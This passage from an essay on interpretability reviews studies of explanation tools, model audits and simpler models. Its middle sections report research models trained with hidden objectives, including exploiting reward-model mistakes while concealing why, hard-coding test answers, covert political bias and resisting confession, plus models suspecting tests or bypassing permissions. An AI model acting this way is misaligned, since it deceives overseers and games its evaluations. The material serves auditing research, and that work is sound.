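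Kaur and colleagues had no group without a tool, so we can't tell from their exercise whether the plots helped, but having them was not enough. In the exercise and a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. Some trusted a tool because it was publicly available and produced charts. Participants also leaned towards deploying the model after noticing something suspicious about it, even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

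Later work has not overturned these findings. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and ordinary users misused these tools, trusted them too much and misjudged the model or its data. Most data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues said that their methods often disagreed, which is consistent with these findings.

### What firms use explanations for

The exercise gave each data scientist a finished model to examine alone, which is only part of the job in a firm. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, most of them data scientists or machine learning engineers. They sorted the people involved into builders, breakers and consumers. Breakers are doctors, product managers or auditors who know the subject or the law and look for faults in the builders' models. Consumers use the models'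 outputs and include bank staff.

Builders at banks start working on interpretability before they have a model. They meet with business analysts to choose inputs that make sense to them, and some write a document with the auditors that explains each input and why using it is legal. Once they have a model, they try it on cases where they know what it should do. Many had experimented with LIME and SHAP to understand single predictions but were generally uneasy about both tools. One data scientist in finance found that LIME gave very different results from run to run. The same person found SHAP more consistent but wasn't sure that this was good enough.

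Much of the effort goes into explaining the model to colleagues and into faults that lie outside it. The lead data scientist at a software company described a wrong output that might have come from the model or from somebody reusing old settings, and called working out which "the grueling part". An explanation of the model addresses only the first possibility. Hong and colleagues recruited interviewees through acquaintances and recorded what they said about their work, so the interviews can't show how much time any tool saves.

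*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020) also studied how organisations use explanations. It found that most of the explanation methods in use served engineers debugging a model, not the people its decisions affected.

Debugging is a hard test for explanations because engineers usually don't know what fault they are looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on a planted cue and tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who had not been told about it. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

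This fits the chest X-ray case. If a map highlights the word "portable" in a corner of the image, a reader can see at once that something is wrong. If it highlights a blurred background, she sees only that the network looked at the background, and has to think of blur as a possible explanation herself.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

People who audit a language model have the same problem, since they may not know what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a practice audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a known fault. The researchers had trained it to get high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate a chatbot's answers during its training. The model had learned about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. It exploited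 these mistakes, for example by adding chocolate to an omelette recipe, without revealing why.

Four teams of researchers who knew none of this investigated the model. After exploring it freely, each team had to explain one of the odd behaviours and list others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes. They could then read the list or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which failed, was the only one without access to the training data.

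On the most successful team, one researcher found the crucial training data in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active until one led to the documents. But Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well. The result is therefore weak evidence that looking inside the model saved time.

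The autoencoder did have an advantage when the researchers started from the omelette recipe. A search for similar texts returned only recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features made the model add chocolate.

### The same audit with activations in words

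Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the audit with AI agents as the investigators. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs without seeing any training data. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even when they had other interpretability tools.

For this test, the researchers had trained the autoencoder on ordinary text that did not mention the 52 mistakes, so the tool must have drawn on what the audited model itself had learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a typical success in which the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found that the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known biases of reward models. The tool helped the agent connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but it did not significantly increase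 the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

The advantage disappeared when the agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the documents. Search alone worked well there, and the autoencoder was close to a distraction. The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder trained on a later layer described individual behaviours but not their connection with reward models, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer could easily choose the wrong layer.

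A success rate of 13 per cent may still be useful if each run is cheap. If an auditor ran the agent ten times, and the runs were independent, at least one report would be right about 75 per cent of the time. However, most of the reports would be wrong, and she would have to find out which, if any, were right.

### Thirteen sets of tools

A single practice model may happen to suit one tool, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models, four trained for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

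With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools each used a second language model to write a varied batch of prompts and gave the agent all the answers at once. With these tools, it succeeded in 51.6, 53.2 and 58.0 per cent of runs. When the agent wrote the prompts for the same three techniques itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, so the gain came from automating that work.

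Tools that read or alter the model's internals helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models that researchers had trained most thoroughly not to confess, the same tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with conversation alone. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

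For some behaviours, the gains were larger than these averages. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed particular laws. On the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found this behaviour through conversation in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with sparse autoencoder features, because features about governance and regulation indicated which subject to raise. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that write prompts.

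Sheshadri and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each tool's output contained the information needed to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the prompting techniques, the agent never used it. At other times a tool took up too much of the agent's attention. Agents that read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents without the summaries. Agents with the summaries identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but identified the withholding of information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60 without them.

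The agent sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the tests. Features about the input and output of programming problems suggested this, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. People made similar mistakes in Kaur and colleagues' exercise, even though the jump at age 38 was on the screen. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use the tools better. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so current agents may already do better than their figures suggest.

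### When a model will not explain itself

A tool for inspecting a model's internals may seem useful only because nobody tried asking the model properly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule. One rule, for example, uses three of ten facts about a car to determine whether to buy it. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third received no training in explaining.

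An AI system received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one other source of information, and predicted 90 more. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| **The model's own explanation** | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
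| **Gradient** | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| **Relevance patching, a refined relative of the gradient** | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| **Sparse autoencoder features** | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| **Circuit tracing** | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

If the model explains itself truthfully, asking it is the best method. If it does not, gradients and relevance patching add three to five points, and the other tools don't help reliably. Relevance patching helped most when there was little other evidence. With three decisions instead of ten, it added about ten points for models that gave no explanation or a false one.

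Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that did not use the model's internals. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and had them vote on each new case. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent, almost the same as relevance patching for the models that gave false explanations. The program had an advantage because it was designed to search only for decision trees, and every rule was one. Even so, its scores suggest that the AI system could have achieved much of the improvement it got from relevance patching by making better use of the examples.

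Better engineering of the tools made little difference. An AI agent spent 25.5 hours and about $600 on 78 attempts to improve the system and gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

### Predicting what an edit will do

All these audits used behaviours that researchers had implanted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviours that arose naturally. Their system, CHIVE, collects such behaviours in four steps:

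1. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. Another language model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge checks how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a random-number function, randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it said that randomNum(10, 2) gives values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" had caused the mistake, which appeared in only one of 30 answers after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

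The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only claims that were clearly true, where the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, or clearly false, where it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent had chosen to test them.

A second agent then reads the conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. It can't run the edit, but in some versions of the test it can use a tool up to five times to read the model's activations. The score is the chance that the agent gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

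| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers varied how many times the agent could use a tool and how much it could read each time, repeated the test on a second model, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the instructions and settings, but none of this helped.

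### Why reading the activations did not help

The agents did pay attention to the tools. In the random-number case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a number "between min and max", which helped the agent see that the names mattered. The autoencoder misled the agent in another case, where a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent decided that the default didn't matter. Without the descriptions, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

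More often, the tools repeated information the agent could already read. Their output usually included both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues found such a statement in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47 per cent of true claims, but also for 30 per cent of false ones. Adding these hints to the agent's prediction from the conversation improved its score by 0.001.

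When the agents found no explicit link in the descriptions, they tended to conclude that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

Defenders of these tools often say they are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Claude's Russian replies to English messages seemed to be an example, since the tool's descriptions led researchers to faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues described that behaviour and three others from the same work to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes, and asked each for five possible explanations. In every case the true cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. People who already knew the causes wrote the accounts of the behaviours given to the models,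 which may have made guessing easier. Still, a researcher could get such a list in seconds, before reading any activations.

The researchers also trained models to predict their own reactions to edits. The trained models did much better than untrained ones, and almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted those reactions equally well. The training had taught both models how one of them tends to behave, and the results gave no sign that a model has access to its own workings that an outsider lacks.

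### What a model represents and what caused its answer

The natural-language autoencoder helped in Anthropic's audit but not in CHIVE, and Karvonen and colleagues think implanted behaviours explain the difference. Narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations that are unrelated to the conversation. If the autoencoder's description of the activations mentions reward models while the model is writing an omelette recipe, an auditor has a clue that the text doesn't contain. The behaviours in CHIVE come from details of the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", which an auditor can read directly.

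This can't be the whole explanation, because every rule in Pando was implanted too, and most tools still failed there. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into likely next words. Zhong and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the variation in its scores came from which input was being scored, and only about 2 per cent from whether the model's rule used that input. For relevance patching, whether the rule used the input accounted for 56 per cent. The logit lens showed that the model represented a car's colour, for example, while relevance patching showed whether the colour affected the decision.

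A tool that reads activations can therefore correctly identify what a model represents but give little help in finding what caused its answer. Anthropic's researchers could tell that the reward-model features caused the chocolate in the model's answer because they switched those features on and off. Karvonen and colleagues did not let their agents do this because it is close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict. They also did not test circuit tracing. Their result is evidence against relying on activations alone, but it does not show whether other ways of looking inside a model would work better.

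The test also differs from how companies use these tools. Anyone who can run a model can find out what an edit does by making it, and a CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars in AI charges. Auditors turn to activations when they can't make a clean edit. Anthropic, for example, uses natural-language autoencoders to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. It found such signs on 26 per cent of the problems in a common programming test and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed as frequent, as they should if the tool detects real suspicion. These results do not show whether the suspicion changed what the model did.

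In a post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues say that most of the behaviours they studied were simple mistakes or odd choices in stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing, so the tools could work better in such cases. But they also say that reports on new models often imply a cause without testing it. For example, a finding that a model saw bypassing a permission as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it had it seen this as illegitimate. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive, testing them with an edit where possible, and stating which evidence came from the tool and which a reader could have found in the conversation.

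## Whether a model that is easier to inspect must be less accurate

An engineer who cannot rely on tools for explaining a black box may want a model she can read instead. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. This may mean that they fit past cases less closely, that they make more mistakes on new cases, or that the harm from the extra mistakes outweighs the time saved. A model can fit past cases less closely and still predict new ones better, and a small loss of accuracy may do little harm.

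### Why a closer fit does not guarantee better predictions

Limiting a model's complexity never helps it fit past cases, because the limit only removes options. The lender from the earlier sections could use a full table, with a separate risk for each of the four kinds of applicant, or a simpler sum of a starting value, one contribution for a late payment and one for high debt. Every such sum can be written as a table, so the best table must fit past borrowers at least as well as the best sum.

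New applicants are different, because the lender has to estimate its numbers from a limited group of past borrowers, whose defaults depend partly on luck. Suppose the true risks are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, as in the lender's table, and the lender has records of n past borrowers of each kind. The average squared difference between the estimated risk and the true risk is then

full table: 0.175 / n

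sum: 0.0025 + 0.131 / n

The 0.0025 is the squared error that remains with even the best sum, which is wrong by 0.05 for every kind of applicant. The terms with n come from chance, and they are smaller for the sum because it has three numbers to estimate instead of four.

| Past borrowers of each kind | Error of the full table | Error of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.0175 | 0.0156 |
| **100** | 0.0018 | 0.0038 |

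On average, the sum predicts better than the table with up to 17 borrowers of each kind, and worse with 18 or more. The lender can't choose between them by how well they fit the borrowers used for training, because the table always fits those at least as well. It has to test both on borrowers left out of training.

Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2019) gave the cost of simplicity a formal definition in *The Price of Interpretability*. They treat a model as something a person builds up in steps, such as adding one input to a linear model or one branch to a decision tree. The simplest measure of how hard a model is to understand is the number of steps. A more general version also considers how well the model predicts after each step, which favours models whose first few steps already do most of the work. They then look for the model that minimises

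error + λ × difficulty

This resembles the formula that programs use to train readable models, with λ in place of C. Here, though, the aim is to try many values of λ and see how much error each reduction in difficulty adds. That added error is the price. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common and the lender knows the true risks, it faces these choices:

| Model | Average squared error |
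|---|---|
| **The same risk for everyone** | 0.0350 |
| **Late payment only** | 0.0125 |
| **Late payment and high debt** | 0.0025 |
| **Both, plus an extra term for having both** | 0 |

Leaving out the extra term makes predictions worse by 0.0025, while leaving out debt as well makes them worse by 0.0125. If the lender has to estimate the risks from only 10 borrowers of each kind, the sum without the extra term predicts new applicants better than the full table does.

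### Where the belief in a trade-off came from

Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped invent the tree-growing program CART, wrote in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and random forests, which combine many trees, an F. Using a forest instead of a single tree reduced the error rate from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent on a dataset of printed letters, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent on a dataset about diabetes. These results show that a forest often beats a single greedy tree, sometimes by very little, but leave open how forests compare with the additive models and optimised trees that came later.

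The belief spread further through a chart that DARPA, the US military's research agency, published in 2016 for its programme on explainable AI. The chart ranked deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the reverse. Rudin objected in 2018 that the chart was not based on data. She also asked whether it made sense to compare a tree-growing program from 1984 with the neural networks of 2018.

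Her other objection is that such comparisons use a fixed dataset, whereas engineers on a real project correct their data as they learn about it. Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, interviewed Rudin about her early work on New York's power grid. The data included barely understandable repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Rudin first tried a black box, which recommended repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models, which the power company's engineers could read. They helped her correct both the models and the data, and the simple models became more accurate than the black boxes. This is one researcher's recollection, but it shows how a readable model could end up more accurate even if it is less accurate at first.

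### The argument from many good models

Breiman's essay also described an effect that Rudin later used against the trade-off. He noticed that many different models often predict the same data about equally well, and named this after *Rashomon*, a film in which four characters give different accounts of a crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, used it to argue that accurate simple models often exist:

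1. Take a large class of complex models, and find the lowest error that any of them achieves on past cases.
2. Collect every model in the class whose error is at most θ higher than this. These models are the Rashomon set.
3. Divide the size of the set by the size of the whole class. The result, called the Rashomon ratio, is the share of models that do almost as well as the best one.
4. Consider the simple models within the class. If they are spread throughout it, a larger Rashomon set is more likely to include one of them.
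5. Search only among the simple models. Since there are fewer of them, one that does well on past cases is less likely to have done so by luck.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the 100,000 models in a class are good, and that the 526 simple models in the class are a random sample of it. The chance that none of the simple models is good is about 0.99 to the power of 526, or half a per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of the models in the class were good, the sample would need about 5,000 models for the chance to be that small.

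If at least one simple model is good, Semenova and colleagues can also limit how far behind the simple models are. With probability 1 − ε,

error of the best simple model on past cases ≤ error of the best complex model on all cases + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

Here n is the number of past cases, and γ is how much higher a "good" model's error on all cases, including future ones, may be than the best complex model's. With 10,000 past cases, a γ of 0.01 and 99 per cent certainty, the best simple model's error on past cases is at most about 2.5 percentage points higher than the best complex model's error on all cases.

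The argument depends on an assumption that nobody can check, because it concerns errors on future cases. The random sample is also unrealistic, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments with decision trees on 38 datasets, even the "large" Rashomon ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent, so a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to be likely to include a good one.

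Another theorem replaces the random sample with two conditions: every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and models that are close have similar errors. These conditions are more realistic, but engineers can't easily verify them for most methods. In the experiments, "almost as good" meant within five percentage points, which may be too large a gap for a hospital. "Simple" in these theorems means that the model comes from a smaller class, which doesn't guarantee that a person can read it.

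On the datasets with the largest Rashomon ratios, five standard methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, came within about five points of each other in accuracy. So if an engineer tries several methods and they do about equally well, it is probably worth looking for a readable model. Semenova and colleagues caution that the decision trees they used to estimate the ratios may not be suitable for other kinds of data, such as images.

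### What noise adds

Breiman's two datasets suggest that we should expect many good models when the outcome has a lot of noise, the term researchers use for its unpredictable part. People can usually tell which letter they are looking at, but nobody can tell for certain from a few measurements who has diabetes.

Noise in the outcomes reduces the measured advantage of a more accurate model. Suppose a complex model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and a simple one in 12 per cent. If chance then reverses a fifth of the outcomes, their error rates rise to 26 and 27.2 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. The measured error rates also vary more from sample to sample, so an engineer needs more cases to find out which model is better.

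In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how noise leads engineers to simpler models. Noise makes results vary more, so complex models do much worse on new cases than on their training data. Engineers notice this when they test the models on data they had set aside, so they switch to a simpler class of models. Good models make up a larger share of that class, and some of them may be simpler still.

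The researchers tested parts of this account. On four datasets, the decision trees that did best in testing got shallower as they added more noise. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as they allowed deeper trees or more inputs in linear models. They say the link between noise and a large number of good models rests more on experiments than on tight proofs.

In the interview, Rudin goes further and says that data about loans, crime and healthcare are often too noisy to support complex models. That also depends on how much data an organisation has. Individual defaults in the lender's example are very hard to predict, yet 18 borrowers of each kind were enough to make the more complex table the better choice. More inputs or smaller differences between groups would require many more borrowers, but a bank with millions of records may have enough.

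### Comparisons on tables of data

Researchers have long known that simple models come close to the accuracy of complex ones on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of much more complex ones. The remaining difference can still matter. Suppose that guessing the most common outcome is wrong 30 per cent of the time and a complex model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A simple model that achieves 90 per cent of this improvement is wrong 12 per cent of the time, so it makes 2,000 more errors than the complex model in 100,000 cases.

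Additive models have since become more flexible. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used kinds of model, using 20 datasets and 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" on such data. This refutes the idea that only black boxes can be accurate, but an additive model can still be less accurate on a particular dataset.

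*Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* compares additive models with black boxes at predicting which intensive care patients would die and how long patients would stay. The additive models scored 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower on a measure called the area under the curve. For deaths, this is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives. The number of errors also depends on the risk at which the hospital chooses to act, so a loss of half a point on this measure doesn't mean 500 more errors in 100,000 cases.

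Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had tested both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. The papers' authors preferred the neural network on 27 per cent of the datasets and the additive model on 19 per cent. They found the two equivalent on 9 per cent and gave no clear verdict on the rest. To get past these verdicts, Doohan and colleagues compared the reported scores with

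log(error of the additive model / error of the neural network)

The measure is zero when the errors are equal and positive when the network is better. No type of model was consistently better in the comparison. Networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, though this advantage shrank over the years.

The networks in these papers were mostly small, which limits how far a company today can rely on the review. Of the networks whose depth the papers reported, 70 per cent had only one hidden layer. The median dataset was also small, with 1,400 cases and seven inputs. The review is good evidence that an ecologist with a modest dataset loses little accuracy by choosing an additive model, but weaker evidence that the same is true for a bank.

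Additive models do worst when the outcome depends on particular combinations of many inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose accuracy on such data but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Engineers can add terms for pairs of inputs, but terms for larger combinations soon become too numerous and too hard to read.

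Readable models now also face stronger competition from tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are large networks that developers train in advance for use on new tables. In a benchmark by the industry analyst AIMultiple, the best of these averaged an area under the curve of 85.5 per cent on medium-sized datasets that mix numbers and categories, against 83.4 for the best boosted trees. On small datasets, logistic regression scored 91.2 per cent when all the inputs were numbers, against 93.7 for the leading foundation model, but only 77.5 when the inputs were mixed. Comparisons that predate foundation models may therefore understate how much accuracy an engineer now gives up by choosing a readable model.

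An engineer can lose accuracy by choosing the wrong readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, from January 2026, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were best at predicting a number, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not significantly worse. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. Explainable boosting machines also had a slight lead at choosing between two categories, but there was no stable ranking among most of the others, so engineers have to try several. The study included no black boxes, so it does not show how much accuracy engineers lose by insisting on a readable model.

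Making a model simpler can require more computing. In the same benchmark, GOSDT produced much smaller trees than an ordinary program, but they took about 100 times as long to train and were slightly less accurate. A company that trains a tree once and has people read it many times should usually accept the longer training, because a computer's time costs less than a person's.

### Whether the simpler model is easier to understand

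Nearly all these studies assume that some kinds of model are readable and measure only accuracy. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured both readability and accuracy in two public policy settings. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important input, and say how well they thought they understood the model.

They found no direct trade-off, but they also did not find that the supposedly readable models were easier to understand. People sometimes understood a black box just as well. One possible reason is that extra information about a model confuses its users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave the same explanation for why people who saw a model's weights missed its mistakes. An organisation that gives up accuracy for a readable model should therefore check that its staff can use what they are reading, because otherwise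 the model may not save any time.

### Images

Rudin and colleagues say that image models, too, can be easier to interpret without being less accurate, and they cite several examples, including concept bottleneck models. In tests by Koh and colleagues, these models did at least as well as an ordinary network on knee X-rays but misidentified more birds.

However, a doctor can read only the last step of such a model, which turns the concept scores into the estimate. The results show that making this step readable may reduce accuracy only slightly, but not that anyone could make the whole model readable with as little loss. The earlier steps contain most of the computation.

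### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make an entire language model easier to inspect, and measured how much this worsened its performance. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron was connected to only a few other parts.

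To test whether this helped, they chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while it could still do the task well, and counted the connections in the remaining part, called a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

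The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, and copies the second's output to choose the matching closing mark. The models still performed well when the researchers disabled everything outside the circuits for their tasks, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuits.

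Reading a circuit also revealed a fault that might have been hard to find by testing. One model has to close nested lists with two brackets instead of one. Gao and colleagues found that it estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model write too few closing brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

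The team needed about one researcher-day to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they had picked because they seemed simple. Tracing the bracket circuit without examples of the task would probably be much harder, because its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

The larger drawback of sparse models, which have few connections, is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to use. If an ordinary model cost $10,000 to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $1 million to $10 million. An optimal decision tree is more expensive only to train, but a sparse language model would also cost more every time someone used it.

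In models of the same size, removing more connections made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of connections had smaller circuits and better predictions, so developers can recover some of the lost ability by using more computing. But Gao and colleagues have not gotten beyond tens of millions of connections while keeping the model readable, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

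Later work has interpreted sparse models in more detail but has not removed this drawback. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have meanings that people can check. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models did, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of whether a quotation mark was single or double, and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. With this approach, a company could keep its more capable model, but somebody would have to check that the sparse model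 explains it correctly.

### When half a point is worth giving up

Suppose a company handles 100,000 cases a year and can choose between a black box and a readable model that is half a percentage point less accurate. The readable model will make 500 more errors a year. It will also save the staff 300 hours of investigation, which at $80 an hour is worth $24,000.

| Cost of one error | Cost of 500 errors | Result of choosing the readable model |
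|---|---|---|
| **$40** | $20,000 | saves $4,000 |
| **$100** | $50,000 | loses $26,000 |

The two models cost the same when

cost of one error = (hours saved × cost of an hour) / (accuracy lost × number of cases)

which is $48 here. If the company handled 200,000 cases, the figure would fall to $24, because errors increase with every case, whereas the time people need to understand a model may not. Readable models are therefore easiest to justify when a company has few cases and many questions about the model.

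The company also needs a good estimate of the accuracy it would lose. Suppose it tested both models on 10,000 cases, and exactly one model was right in 4 per cent of them. The estimated half-point loss in accuracy would then have a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way. The readable model could make anywhere from 100 to 900 more errors a year, costing $4,000 to $36,000 at $40 each. The company can't tell from this test which model is cheaper, so it may be worth collecting more test cases before deciding.

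The estimate of the hours needs the same care, since the staff may not find the readable model any easier to understand. The estimate of the harm from an error should also include harm to people other than the model's user. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant loses only the profit on the loan, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house.

Faults in the data can make accuracy figures misleading. A hospital that compared the pneumonia models only by their accuracy on similar patients would have overlooked the readable model's advantage in revealing the asthma pattern.
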